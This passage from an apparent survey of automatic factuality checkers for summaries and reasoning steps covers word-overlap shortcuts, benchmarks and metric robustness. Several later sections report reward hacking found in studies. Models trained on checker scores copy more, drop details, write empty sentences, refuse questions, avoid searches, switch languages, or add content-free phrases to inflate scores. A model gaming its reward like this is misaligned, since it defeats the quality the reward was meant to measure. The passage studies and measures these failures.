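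McCoy and colleagues describe three versions of the overlap shortcut, each a special case of the one above it:

| Shortcut | Assumption | Example where it fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
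| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

To test whether models use these shortcuts, they generated HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. Each shortcut gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. The sentences are about people such as doctors, lawyers and actors, any of whom could plausibly do the same thing to any other, so a model can't rely on which version sounds more likely.

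The four models in the test, all trained on MultiNLI, answered "entailment" almost every time. They got nearly all the entailed pairs right, but scored below 10% on most groups of non-entailed pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Decomposable attention and ESIM, which had done little or nothing for reranking summaries, were close to zero on all of these groups. BERT was a little better but very uneven. It got 39% right for pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none right when the second sentence swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

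People don't seem to rely on word overlap to judge entailment. Crowdworkers found HANS fairly hard, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on entailed (75%) and non-entailed (77%) pairs. Three linguists averaged 97%.

The shortcut may explain why all five models in the reranking study accepted the false sentence about Malcolm Fraser's home, since most of the sentence's words come from the article. But HANS consists of artificial sentences with complete word overlap, and the models date from 2019 or earlier. How much the shortcut matters for summaries depends on how often false summary sentences reuse the source's words.

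### Word overlap as a checker

Counting shared words is a surprisingly good way to check summaries on the SummaC benchmark, though it would be a poor one if such sentences were common. In Zha and colleagues' comparison, ROUGE-2's average AUC was within three points of SummaC-Conv's.

ROUGE normally compares a machine's summary with one that a person wrote, but here it compared the summary with the source. A copy of the scoring code on Hugging Face shows how. The program splits both texts into sentences and computes an F-score for every pair of sentences:

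F = 2 × (shared word pairs) / (word pairs in source sentence + word pairs in summary sentence)

The word-overlap baseline takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these scores. Zero-shot SummaC does the same with entailment probabilities instead of shared word pairs, so comparing the two roughly measures what the entailment model adds.

| Dataset | ROUGE-2 | SummaC, zero-shot | SummaC-Conv | AlignScore |
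|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 70.5 | 73.6 | 67.2 | 86.4 |
| XSumFaith | 65.9 | 58.0 | 70.3 | 75.8 |
| Polytope | 83.7 | 87.5 | 81.8 | 92.4 |
| FactCC | 76.0 | 83.7 | 92.3 | 93.7 |
| SummEval | 87.2 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| FRANK | 85.3 | 85.3 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| **Average** | **78.1** | **79.0** | **81.0** | **88.6** |
| Average without FactCC | 78.5 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 87.5 |

The entailment model adds 0.9 points on average. Without the FactCC test set, it adds nothing, and SummaC-Conv's lead over ROUGE-2 shrinks to 0.3 points. AlignScore beats ROUGE-2 more consistently, by 4 to 18 points on each of the six datasets.

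ROUGE-2 isn't a particularly good measure of copying. Suppose a summary sentence consists of ten consecutive words from a thirty-word source sentence. All 9 of its pairs of adjacent words appear in the source sentence, but the source sentence has 29 pairs, so the F-score is 18/38, or 0.47. A measure that ignored the rest of the source sentence would give 1, and might do better on the benchmark.

The way Zha and colleagues prepared the data also affects these figures. Some summaries were entirely in lower case, so they restored capital letters to match the source, which they think explains why BLEU, another overlap measure, did better than in earlier studies. Unlike Laban and colleagues, they didn't count omissions or irrelevant additions as errors in Polytope. That difference, more than a badly placed cutoff, probably explains why zero-shot SummaC's balanced accuracy on Polytope rose from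 62.0% in the original tests to 81.0% in theirs.

Although ROUGE-2 and SummaC get similar results on summaries, SummaC does more than count shared words. In PAWS, the paraphrase dataset, paired sentences share nearly all their words. ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, has an AUC of 50.2 there, the same as guessing. ROUGE-2 reaches 68.6 because changing the word order breaks up some of the word pairs it counts. A RoBERTa entailment model trained on MultiNLI reaches 81.3 and zero-shot SummaC reaches 89.0, so these models use word order, which BERT mostly failed to do on HANS. Using word order adds little to their scores on the summary benchmark, presumably because unsupported summaries there usually also overlap less with the source.

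### How closely the scores follow copying

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, measured the dependence more directly. They call an attribute S of a text, such as its length, a spurious correlate if it goes along with human judgements H on the usual test data but not on a carefully constructed test set. A checker F is spuriously correlated with S if it meets two conditions:

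1. F agrees closely with H on the usual data but not on the constructed set.
2. F still follows S on the constructed set.

For summaries, they measured overlap in two ways. Coverage is the percentage of the summary's words that appear in the article. Density is the average length of the passages it copies. Shuffling the words of a copied sentence leaves its coverage at 100% but reduces its density to almost nothing.

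Across CNN/DailyMail summaries from 16 summarizers, FactCC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human faithfulness ratings and 0.59 with density, a measure of word overlap with the source. For DAE, which judges grammatical links between words, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

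A perfect checker's scores would also correlate with density, but only as strongly as faithfulness does. If density's correlation with the human ratings is 0.38, like DAE's, then correlations with density of 0.59 and 0.76 are both too high. Inconsistent human ratings would make the link between density and faithfulness look weaker than it is, but they would have to be very inconsistent to explain a gap this large.

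The same figures give a rough idea of how much the checkers know beyond density. The formula for a partial correlation, which holds density S constant, is

(r_FH − r_FS · r_HS) / √((1 − r_FS²)(1 − r_HS²)).

With r_HS at 0.38, controlling for copying lowers the correlation with human ratings from 0.36 to about 0.18 for FactCC and from 0.38 to about 0.15 for DAE. So on this data, neither checker was much use for comparing summaries that copy to the same extent.

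Developers often use a checker to decide which of two summarizers is more faithful, so Durmus and colleagues tested this use too. They counted how often each measure agreed with human ratings on which summarizer was more faithful, first for all pairs and then only among summarizers that were both abstractive (density below 30) and faithful (average rating above 4.5 out of 5). This second group included the best systems of the time.

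| Measure | All pairs of summarizers | Abstractive and faithful only |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |

Some drop was inevitable because the human ratings in the second group are close together, so chance affects more of the comparisons. But chance would pull the figures towards 50%, and all of them are below 50%. Both checkers, like density, usually gave the higher score to the less faithful summarizer. The second group is a subset of only 16 summarizers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

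Durmus and colleagues recommend comparing every new checker with simple measures like these. For example, *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) reports how its metrics correlate with such measures, but the practice is far from standard.

### Easy and hard summaries

Durmus and colleagues tested FactCC and DAE, which are old, but not SummaC or its successors. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) covered a newer set. They also built a checker by training a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone: shared word pairs, shared names, the similarity of sentence embeddings, the proportions of new words and new sentences, and how much shorter the summary is than the source. They tested it on datasets that weren't used in training.

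The surface network did about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval on document summaries, and better than them on dialogue summaries. It did worse than AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4 prompted for a score. Its features go a little beyond word overlap because they include sentence embeddings, which capture some similarity of meaning.

Ramprasad and Wallace also used a classifier based on surface features to sort summaries into easy, medium and hard. Easy summaries can be judged from those features alone. All the checkers did worse on the hard summaries, and SummaC's score dropped sharply.

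The drop probably exaggerates how much the checkers depend on surface features. Any checker that gives these features some weight, even a sensible amount, will score lower on summaries selected because the features fail. Mislabelled summaries will also tend to fall in the hard group, because a wrong label often disagrees with the features. The split is more useful for comparing checkers, and SummaC does poorly in that comparison.

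In another experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace trained the network to predict each checker's scores instead of the human labels. Its predictions correlated moderately to strongly with the real scores, with the weakest correlations for UniEval and the GPT-4 prompt. They say this shows only that the checkers might be relying on surface features. Even a checker that interpreted both texts perfectly would give scores partly predictable from overlap.

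### Corrections and harmless edits

Editing a summary and scoring it again is a better test of cause and effect. Earlier tests, including *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?* by Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), mainly inserted errors to see which kinds a checker would detect. Ramprasad and Wallace compared corrections with harmless edits. They took summaries from the GenAudit dataset that people had marked as unfaithful and corrected with as few changes as possible. For the harmless edits, they had a GPT-4 model rewrite the unfaithful versions without changing the facts, for example by paraphrasing, reordering sentences or replacing words with synonyms.

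A good checker's score should rise after a correction and stay put after a harmless edit.

| Checker | After a factual correction | After harmless edits |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No change on average | Large rise when the edit adds an irrelevant source sentence |
| SummaC-Conv | Small rise or none | Large rise from an added sentence; more sensitive to harmless edits than to corrections |
| UniEval | Small rise | Similar rise from an added sentence; more sensitive to harmless edits than to corrections |
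| AlignScore | Clear rise | Similar rise from an added sentence; some change after many other edits |
| MiniCheck | Clear rise | Smaller rise from an added sentence; some change after many other edits |
| GPT-4 prompt | Clear rise | Smaller rise from an added sentence; otherwise stable except for negation |

(The paper reports a small rise for SummaC-Conv in one place and no rise in another.)

The added sentence is a weaker test of overlap than it seems. Ramprasad and Wallace argue that adding it shouldn't raise the score, because the original error is still there. But AlignScore and SummaC average over sentences, so adding any supported sentence raises the score. In the earlier example with sentence scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, a fourth sentence that scored 1 would raise the average from 0.67 to 0.75. An error-free entailment model would produce the same rise, so the problem is mainly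 the aggregation rule.

Negation is a better example of a checker penalizing a faithful restatement. One original sentence reads "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day". In the rewrite, the author "did not realize" that the test "was not on the day they thought". Rewrites like this lowered the scores from all the checkers, especially MiniCheck, UniEval and the GPT-4 prompt.

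Low overlap can't be the main reason, since the two versions share many of their words. McCoy and colleagues mention another shortcut that might apply here. The word "not" is common in the contradiction examples of entailment datasets, so a model may treat the word itself as a sign of contradiction. This doesn't explain the GPT-4 prompt's results well, because that method involved no fine-tuning on entailment pairs. Double negatives may also be hard to read, and some of the rewrites may have changed the meaning slightly, since Ramprasad and Wallace checked only a sample of them.

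### When overlap is good evidence

A checker that ignored overlap would lose useful information. Looking for long copied passages is a reasonable way to judge a summary when there isn't time to read the article closely. For CNN/DailyMail summaries, density, which measures how long the copied passages are, identified the more faithful summarizer in 81% of pairs, and no existing checker in that study did better.

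Whether the correlation is "spurious" therefore depends on what the checker is for. Durmus and colleagues use a definition that refers to a test set where overlap no longer correlates with faithfulness. Such a test matters little to a developer whose summarizer copies nearly everything, but a great deal to one whose summarizer rewords nearly everything, as their results for abstractive systems suggest.

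Zha and colleagues report correlations with human ratings that support this distinction. The averages below cover three datasets of CNN/DailyMail summaries, which stay close to the article, and three of BBC summaries, which don't.

| Measure | CNN/DailyMail | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| AlignScore | 0.71 | 0.41 |

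Every measure is much less accurate on BBC summaries. Correlation falls by more than half for ROUGE-2 and both versions of SummaC, and by about two-fifths for AlignScore. These are averages, and results vary widely between BBC datasets. On the summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled, ROUGE-2 has a correlation of 0.28, while zero-shot SummaC has only 0.06. On another BBC dataset, ROUGE-2 has 0.14 and zero-shot SummaC has 0.44. Differences in overlap can't fully explain the gap between the two news sources, because the datasets also differ in how people labelled them and in how many summaries are unfaithful.

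Word overlap is least useful for comparing texts that all have about the same amount of it. This is true of summaries from good abstractive summarizers, and it may be true of reasoning steps, since an invalid step can reuse the terms of earlier steps as easily as a valid one.

### Training on pairs that share their words

The obvious remedy is training data in which overlap doesn't predict the label. McCoy and colleagues tried this by adding 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to MultiNLI, an increase of about 8%. Nearly all the models then did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%. This suggests that BERT was already capable of using word order but that MultiNLI had too few examples that required it.

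The models may partly have learned HANS's templates, so McCoy and colleagues also left some sentence types out of training. BERT handled some of these types well, but it got every entailed passive sentence wrong when its training data included only passives that were not entailed. It had probably learned to reject passives, which is another shortcut. On a separate set of comparisons, such as which of two animals is nastier, the extra training helped a lot with short sentences and a little with long ones.

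PAWS and VitaminC apply the same idea to more natural text, using near-identical sentences and passages. AlignScore's training data includes both, and SummaC's entailment model was trained on VitaminC. The table gives AUCs on the TRUE benchmark, and an asterisk means the model's training data included that dataset. The last column averages the AUCs on the eight datasets other than PAWS, VitaminC and FEVER.

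| Checker | PAWS | VitaminC | Eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 68.6 | 59.9 | 72.4 |
| MultiNLI model, whole text | 81.3 | 80.2 | 60.4 |
| UniEval | 80.1 | 79.1 | 78.0 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 89.0 | 97.2* | 78.2 |
| AlignScore | 98.4* | 98.3* | 83.8 |

The scores with asterisks mostly reflect what the models were trained on. SummaC's 89.0 on PAWS is more informative. Splitting the text can't explain its lead over the MultiNLI model, because each PAWS text is a single sentence. Training on VitaminC may help with rearranged words too, but the two models are also built on different networks. Sensitivity to word order isn't enough, though. The MultiNLI model easily beats ROUGE-2 on both sets of look-alike pairs but does much worse on the other datasets (60.4 in the last column), several of which have long sources.

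Zha and colleagues also retrained a small version of AlignScore, leaving out one kind of task at a time. Performance fell most without question answering and second most without fact verification, which includes VitaminC. Leaving out the entailment datasets improved the results on most benchmarks. This could be because those datasets teach the overlap shortcut, but Zha and colleagues suggest instead that the texts in them are too short and that the other tasks have larger and better datasets. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

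Training on deliberately similar pairs has clear limits. AlignScore was trained on hundreds of thousands of them and still missed small changes to names. Durmus and colleagues tested an entailment model for dialogue that was trained on automatically altered evidence. Its scores correlated at 0.37 with human judgements of whether the evidence supported a reply, but at 0.51 with density. Density and coverage both correlated more strongly with the human judgements than the model's scores did.

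### Training a checker to disregard density

Durmus and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. Their checker uses a pretrained network called Electra to turn the article and summary into a vector. One output layer uses the vector to predict whether the summary is faithful, and another uses it to predict density. Training reverses the sign of the density layer's gradient before it reaches the network, so the layer learns to predict density while the network learns to make that prediction harder. Ideally, the vector then contains information about faithfulness but none about density.

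This checker picked the more faithful summarizer in 85.3% of all pairs and in 59.2% of pairs within the abstractive, faithful group. An Electra version of FactCC scored 77.9% and 27.7% on the same comparisons, so the choice of network doesn't explain the improvement. Accuracy also rose on the full set of summarizers, even though density is useful evidence there.

But 59.2% is still not far above chance, and the number of pairs is small. The method also removes only the attribute its designers choose. The designers trained the checker against density and then tested it on a group they had defined partly by density, so the results don't show whether it avoids other shortcuts, such as relying on shared names.

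### Prompted models and their own knowledge

In the editing tests, the GPT-4 prompt was the most robust checker overall. Its score changed clearly after corrections, changed little after most harmless edits, and was hard to inflate with stock phrases that add no content. But in 2024 it was far more expensive to run than MiniCheck.

A language model used as a checker may also judge a claim by what it learned in training instead of by the source. Ramprasad and Wallace found that GPT models often did this when tested on sources from ConflictBank, a dataset whose texts contradict well-known facts. A faithful summary of a false article could therefore fail, and an unsupported but true addition, such as Mr Juncker's first name and title, could pass.

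Ordinary news benchmarks are bad at revealing this problem because most of their articles are true. The source and the model's own knowledge usually agree, so a judge that barely used the source could still get many labels right. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend adding misinformation, controversial claims and fiction to the benchmarks. Their tests used GPT-4-era models, and newer ones may keep to the source better.

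## What happens when text is selected or trained to score well with a checker?

A benchmark tests a checker on texts that weren't written to score well with it. Selection and training are harder tests because they search for texts the checker scores highly, including unsupported ones it wrongly accepts. Results have been mixed. In one study, training with an entailment reward raised the share of summaries that people judged fully supported from 27% to 57%. In another, a similar reward shortened a model's answers from 74 words to 14, most of them copied. Much depends on how far training can move the model and on whether anyone measures more than the checker's score.

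In an invented example, a checker wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported summaries. If a summarizer writes 20 unsupported summaries of one article and the checker's errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that the checker accepts at least one. A program that picks the highest-scoring summary will then pick a wrongly accepted one, even though the checker's error rate per summary is still 5%. Reranking, which had mixed results in 2019, can only choose among summaries that have already been written. Training can also make the summarizer write more summaries that the checker wrongly accepts.

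### Training summarizers with an entailment reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, started with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model that already wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a text, receives a score and becomes more likely to write texts that score well. The score for a summary was

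(1 − α) · log P(entailment) + α · log(p_original / p_trained).

P(entailment) comes from the large T5 entailment model that Honovich and colleagues trained on Adversarial NLI. The summarizer assigns the other two probabilities to the summary, one before training and one after. The second term penalizes summaries that the original summarizer would have been unlikely to write, which keeps the trained summarizer from drifting too far from the original. A larger α strengthens this penalty.

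For 100 articles, three people rated each summary, answering "no" to a question if they saw even a slight fault. The human ratings in the table are percentages of "yes" answers, each with a margin of error of about five points. The two trained versions also used different sampling temperatures, so α isn't the only difference between them.

| | Original | Strong anchor (α = 0.2) | Weak anchor (α = 0.1) |
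|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model accepts | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| People: fully supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| People: contains the important points | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| People: concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

This is a real and large improvement. Filtering unsupported summaries out of the training data with the same entailment model, without reinforcement learning, reached only 31.3%. The summarizer also didn't copy long passages, since density stayed below one word. Coverage rose, but it would also rise if the summarizer stopped inventing names and numbers.

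Some of the gain came from leaving things out. With the weak anchor, summaries were 18% shorter. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries by the strongly anchored version whose classification by the entailment model had changed during training. In 27, the summarizer had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader. For example, two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". The raters evidently didn't mind losing the details, as they also found the new summaries better on importance and conciseness.

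The entailment model became much worse at detecting errors from the summarizer it was used to train, because training removed many of the errors it could detect and left the ones it couldn't. Before this training, the model rejected 36% of the summaries and people rejected 73%, so the model caught at most half of the unsupported ones. After training with the weak anchor, the model rejected 5% and people rejected 43%, so it caught at most an eighth. These limits are approximate because the model's figures cover the whole test set and the human ones cover only 100 articles.

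Most of the remaining errors were small additions. By majority vote, the raters found 39 of the 100 weak-anchor summaries unsupported, and 28 of these added details such as a name, number or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't give his job. The entailment model had accepted most of these additions. A developer who trains with a checker therefore needs a different checker or people to measure how many errors remain. Roit and colleagues also used a question-answering checker called Q², and its score rose from 41.1 to 54.8.

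The method was less stable with small summarizers. When Roit and colleagues applied the strong-anchor settings to a T5 model with 220 million parameters, its summaries shrank to half the length of the BBC's own. The researchers suggest that a larger original model is a better anchor because it gives uninformative summaries a lower probability.

### Copying more and writing less

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured length and copying in a related task, answering questions from retrieved passages. The training reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker, such as Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, classifies as supported. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

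The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on the ASQA question set. "Copied" is the share of words in verbatim runs from the passages. A sentence is "empty" if the checker would accept it given only the question. An example is "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear.

| Training | Reward | Copied | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
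|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| Reward with an anchor | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| Reward with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

In every case, the reward rose but the answers got worse, at least by exact match. Penalizing one shortcut pushed the model towards another. With the copying penalty, it refused to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions.

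The incentive to copy follows from simple arithmetic. If a share ρ of the sentences are copied, and checkers accept copied sentences at rate s_c and the model's own at rate s_a, then the reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

Human annotators labeled 1.9% of copied sentences in an existing set of model answers as unsupported, compared with 12.2% of other sentences. At those rates, raising the copied share from 20% to 80% would raise the reward from 89.9% to 96.0%, even if the model's own sentences got no more reliable. A more accurate checker wouldn't remove this incentive to copy, because even a perfect one would give the higher reward.

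These results conflict less with the summarization study than they seem to. Roit and colleagues always used an anchor, and the anchored version here didn't copy more either. Its answers became 18% shorter, as the BBC summaries did. But losing a detail matters more in an answer than in a summary, because it may be the detail somebody asked for.

Pham and colleagues propose giving credit only to sentences that are supported, not copied and not empty, and comparing individual sentences instead of whole answers. Across four models and five question sets, the median effect was a 38% drop in the error rate of the model's own sentences and a 46% rise in the number of supported ones. These figures come from checkers not used in training, and human annotators confirmed the drop in errors. Two language-model judges rated the answers about as good as the untrained model's, and they didn't rate answers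 from any of the other training methods above the untrained model's either.

A checker's accuracy on a test set may also be a poor guide to how well it works as a reward. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four checkers as rewards for a model that searches medical texts and answers questions. One used a medical language model that does well on balanced entailment tests. In training, it labelled over 97% of claims neutral, so its scores hardly distinguished one answer from another. Another used GPT-4o-mini and accepted 86% of claims. Without safeguards, the model being trained learned to write very short answers. When the researchers blocked that shortcut, it avoided searches, and when they blocked that too, it answered in languages other than English.

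They conclude that a moderately generous checker, a small classifier that accepted 54% of claims, trains better models than a very generous one, but the evidence is weak. Similarity to physicians' answers was 0.600 with the classifier and 0.591 with GPT-4o-mini, but 0.599 with the checker that labelled nearly everything neutral. Most of the improvement over the untrained model must therefore have come from other parts of the reward, including matching the reference answer. The sequence of shortcuts is a more useful finding than this comparison of checkers.

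An obvious way for a model to score well with a reasoning checker is to repeat earlier steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes training small reasoning models with a faithfulness checker that scores each sentence. To detect reward hacking, meaning high scores without the intended improvement, a second model measures how similar each sentence is to the text before it.

### Comparing summarizers that copy equally

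If a new summarizer is more faithful but also copies more, a fair comparison needs an ordinary summarizer that copies just as much. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) built four such summarizers for a headline-writing task, Gigaword. They sorted the training examples by coverage (the share of the headline's words that appear in the source), divided them into four groups, and trained one BART summarizer on each group, with no attempt to improve faithfulness. Three people then judged each headline for 200 articles.

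The four summarizers give a curve of faithfulness against coverage:

| Training data | Coverage of output | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Copying more alone raised faithfulness by 17 points, so a method that improves faithfulness in other ways should lie above this curve. The next table uses straight lines between the four points to estimate the expected faithfulness at each system's coverage. Loss truncation ignores training examples that the model predicts very poorly, and the DAE method trains only on words that the DAE checker labels as supported.

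| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation and DAE both beat ordinary BART, but neither lies above the curve. Ladhak and colleagues infer that most of their improvement comes from copying, which slightly overstates the role of copying for these headlines. The curve is nearly flat in this range, so the extra copying by loss truncation would account for only about 0.6 points of its 3.9-point gain. It is safer to conclude that a developer could have done as well by training on the more extractive examples. With 200 articles per system, differences of a point or two could easily be noise. On a second dataset, of how-to instructions,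 DAE did lie above the curve.

The selector is the only system in the table that uses a checker to choose between finished outputs. From the four summarizers' headlines for an article, it keeps those that FactCC accepts and picks the one with the lowest coverage. Ladhak and colleagues first had to fine-tune FactCC on human judgements of these summarizers' headlines, because the original transferred poorly. The selected headlines were slightly more faithful than ordinary BART's and copied much less, so selecting with a checker can work.

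Better selection could have raised faithfulness much further. When human judgements replaced FactCC in choosing among the same four headlines, faithfulness reached 98.0% at nearly the same coverage. That figure is inflated because the same judgements both chose and scored the headlines, but much of the 14-point gap probably comes from FactCC's mistakes.

Building the curve requires training data in which some summaries copy much more than others, and the curve controls only for copying. A summarizer could score above the curve by writing shorter or vaguer summaries, so length and content need separate checks.

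### Adding a phrase with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace looked for text that directly raises scores. They built a stock phrase from word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries, then added it to the end of other summaries. The phrase stated no facts, so it couldn't make a summary more faithful.

Adding a meaningless ending to summaries raised their scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting factual errors did. The increase was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large language models such as GPT-4 and summaries by much smaller ones. A leaderboard based on these checkers could therefore rank a weaker summarizer above a stronger one if the weaker one added such an ending. Scores from the prompted GPT-4o-mini checker barely changed.

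As with the added source sentences, averaging may explain part of the rise. The phrase alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the summaries, so averaging it with a one-sentence summary would add a little over 0.1. But averaging doesn't explain why a phrase without content scores so well.

Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that such inputs are unusual and that a checker's designers might not expect it to handle them, but reply that people use these checkers on arbitrary summaries. The caveat is reasonable for a developer who checks ordinary summaries once, but weaker when the checker is a training reward, because training will make unusual text common if it scores well. Pham and colleagues saw something similar without anyone designing a phrase. The share of empty sentences rose from 21.5% to 28.5% in the anchored model and to 67.4% in the model with a copying penalty.

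### Checking text while the model writes it

A checker can also guide a model word by word. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) extended entailment to unfinished text. A prefix counts as entailed if the source would entail some sensible completion of it. Once a prefix contains an unsupported detail, no continuation can repair it, so every longer prefix that extends it is unsupported too.

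This definition makes it easy to produce training data from summaries in which someone has marked the first unsupported span. Prefixes that end before the span are entailed, and those that include all of it are not. Harary and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on such prefixes, using spans that GPT-4 had marked or invented, and tested it on prefixes from two human-labelled datasets. The model's F1 scores for unsupported prefixes were 78.1 on the first dataset and 47.6 on the second, compared with 72.9 and 33.3 for MiniCheck. Fewer than 8% of prefixes in the second dataset are unsupported, which makes a high F1 difficult. Early detection was especially hard, with an F1 of 27.0 for prefixes that covered less than a third of a sentence, though the same model without prefix training scored only 4.9.

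During writing, the checker scores the source against the text so far plus each likely next token. If the entailment probability p is below 0.5, the program adds

5 · log(p / (1 − p))

to the token's score before the model chooses. At p = 0.2, this divides the token's weight relative to the others by about 1,000. In one example, the model was about to call a former goalkeeper "Jeremy", the checker gave that name a low probability, and the model wrote "Nicky", the name in the article.

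| Llama model | BBC, unguided | BBC, guided | CNN/DailyMail, unguided | CNN/DailyMail, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| 3 billion | 76.2 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| 8 billion | 81.5 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 90.8 |

The figures are the percentage of summary sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepts. Guidance made generation 1.4 to 2.9 times slower. An earlier method completes and checks a whole summary for every candidate token. It gained about half as much with the smallest model and was about 25 times slower still.

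Scores from a checker other than the guide are better evidence than the guide's own, and GPT-4.1's ratings also improved. But no people rated the summaries, and Harary and colleagues didn't report length or copying. They also tuned the method on MiniCheck's scores, while checking that similarity to the reference summaries didn't fall. The similarity check mattered because MiniCheck's score could rise while the summaries got worse. On CNN/DailyMail development articles, applying the adjustment to every candidate, including well-supported ones, raised the score from 80.7 to 87.9, but they rejected this setting because the summaries became visibly worse.

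The quality of the guiding model also matters. When Harary and colleagues guided the largest Llama model on BBC articles with the entailment model that had no prefix training, its MiniCheck score fell from 81.5 without guidance to 79.7. Even the prefix-trained model relied partly on overlap with the source. The researchers examined 30 unsupported prefixes it had wrongly accepted and attributed a third of the errors to shared words or structures.

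Checking a chain of reasoning as a model writes it is similar to PrefixNLI's task. A finished step is easier to judge than half a sentence because it makes a complete claim. But PrefixNLI always compares the text with a fixed source, whereas a reasoning step may depend on earlier steps that the model wrote.

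## How do entailment checkers perform on reasoning steps?

Entailment models can check a reasoning step against evidence as well as much larger language models, but they are poor at judging whether a step follows from earlier ones. In the main test of both abilities, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model had the highest score on attribution steps and the lowest on logical steps. The low score partly reflects a bias towards rejecting steps, and the format of the test may have made it worse. In a 2026 test on other data, the best prompted language models handled evidence and logic about equally well, while small models trained as step verifiers were clearly weaker on logic.

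### The REVEAL benchmark

Jacovi and colleagues released REVEAL, a dataset for testing step verifiers, in 2024. It contains 1,002 chains of reasoning, with 3,360 steps in total, written by three language models (Flan-PaLM, GPT-3 and Flan-UL2) to answer 704 questions. Some are yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge, some require linking two facts from Wikipedia, some ask whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and some ask for an estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

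Five annotators labelled each step in two separate tasks. In one, they read the whole chain, sorted its steps into attribution and logical steps, and judged the logic. In the other, they compared single attribution steps with Wikipedia paragraphs. Jacovi and colleagues separated the tasks because checking facts and checking inferences can interfere with each other.

Annotators' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.49 for attribution steps and 0.46 for logical steps. Jacovi and colleagues therefore set aside the 18% of chains that had a step on which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed. Verifiers' scores on REVEAL come from the 1,002 clearer chains that remained. The most common problem in the disputed attribution steps was how much general knowledge to assume. Calculations or unit conversions were the most common problem in the disputed logical steps, affecting 42% of them.

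Far more chains had at least one step that the retrieved evidence didn't fully support (77.3%) than had a logically incorrect step (18.5%).

### Strong on evidence, weak on logic

For an attribution step, the verifier gets the step, with names in place of pronouns, and one Wikipedia paragraph, averaging about 100 words. It checks whether the paragraph fully supports the step. A harder version of the task also requires it to separate contradicted steps from merely unsupported ones. For a logical step, it checks whether the step follows from the earlier ones.

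Jacovi and colleagues tested the T5 entailment model that Honovich and colleagues released, along with four language models prompted with up to eight worked examples. The figures are macro-F1 scores, and the bottom row is calculated from the share of each label in the data.

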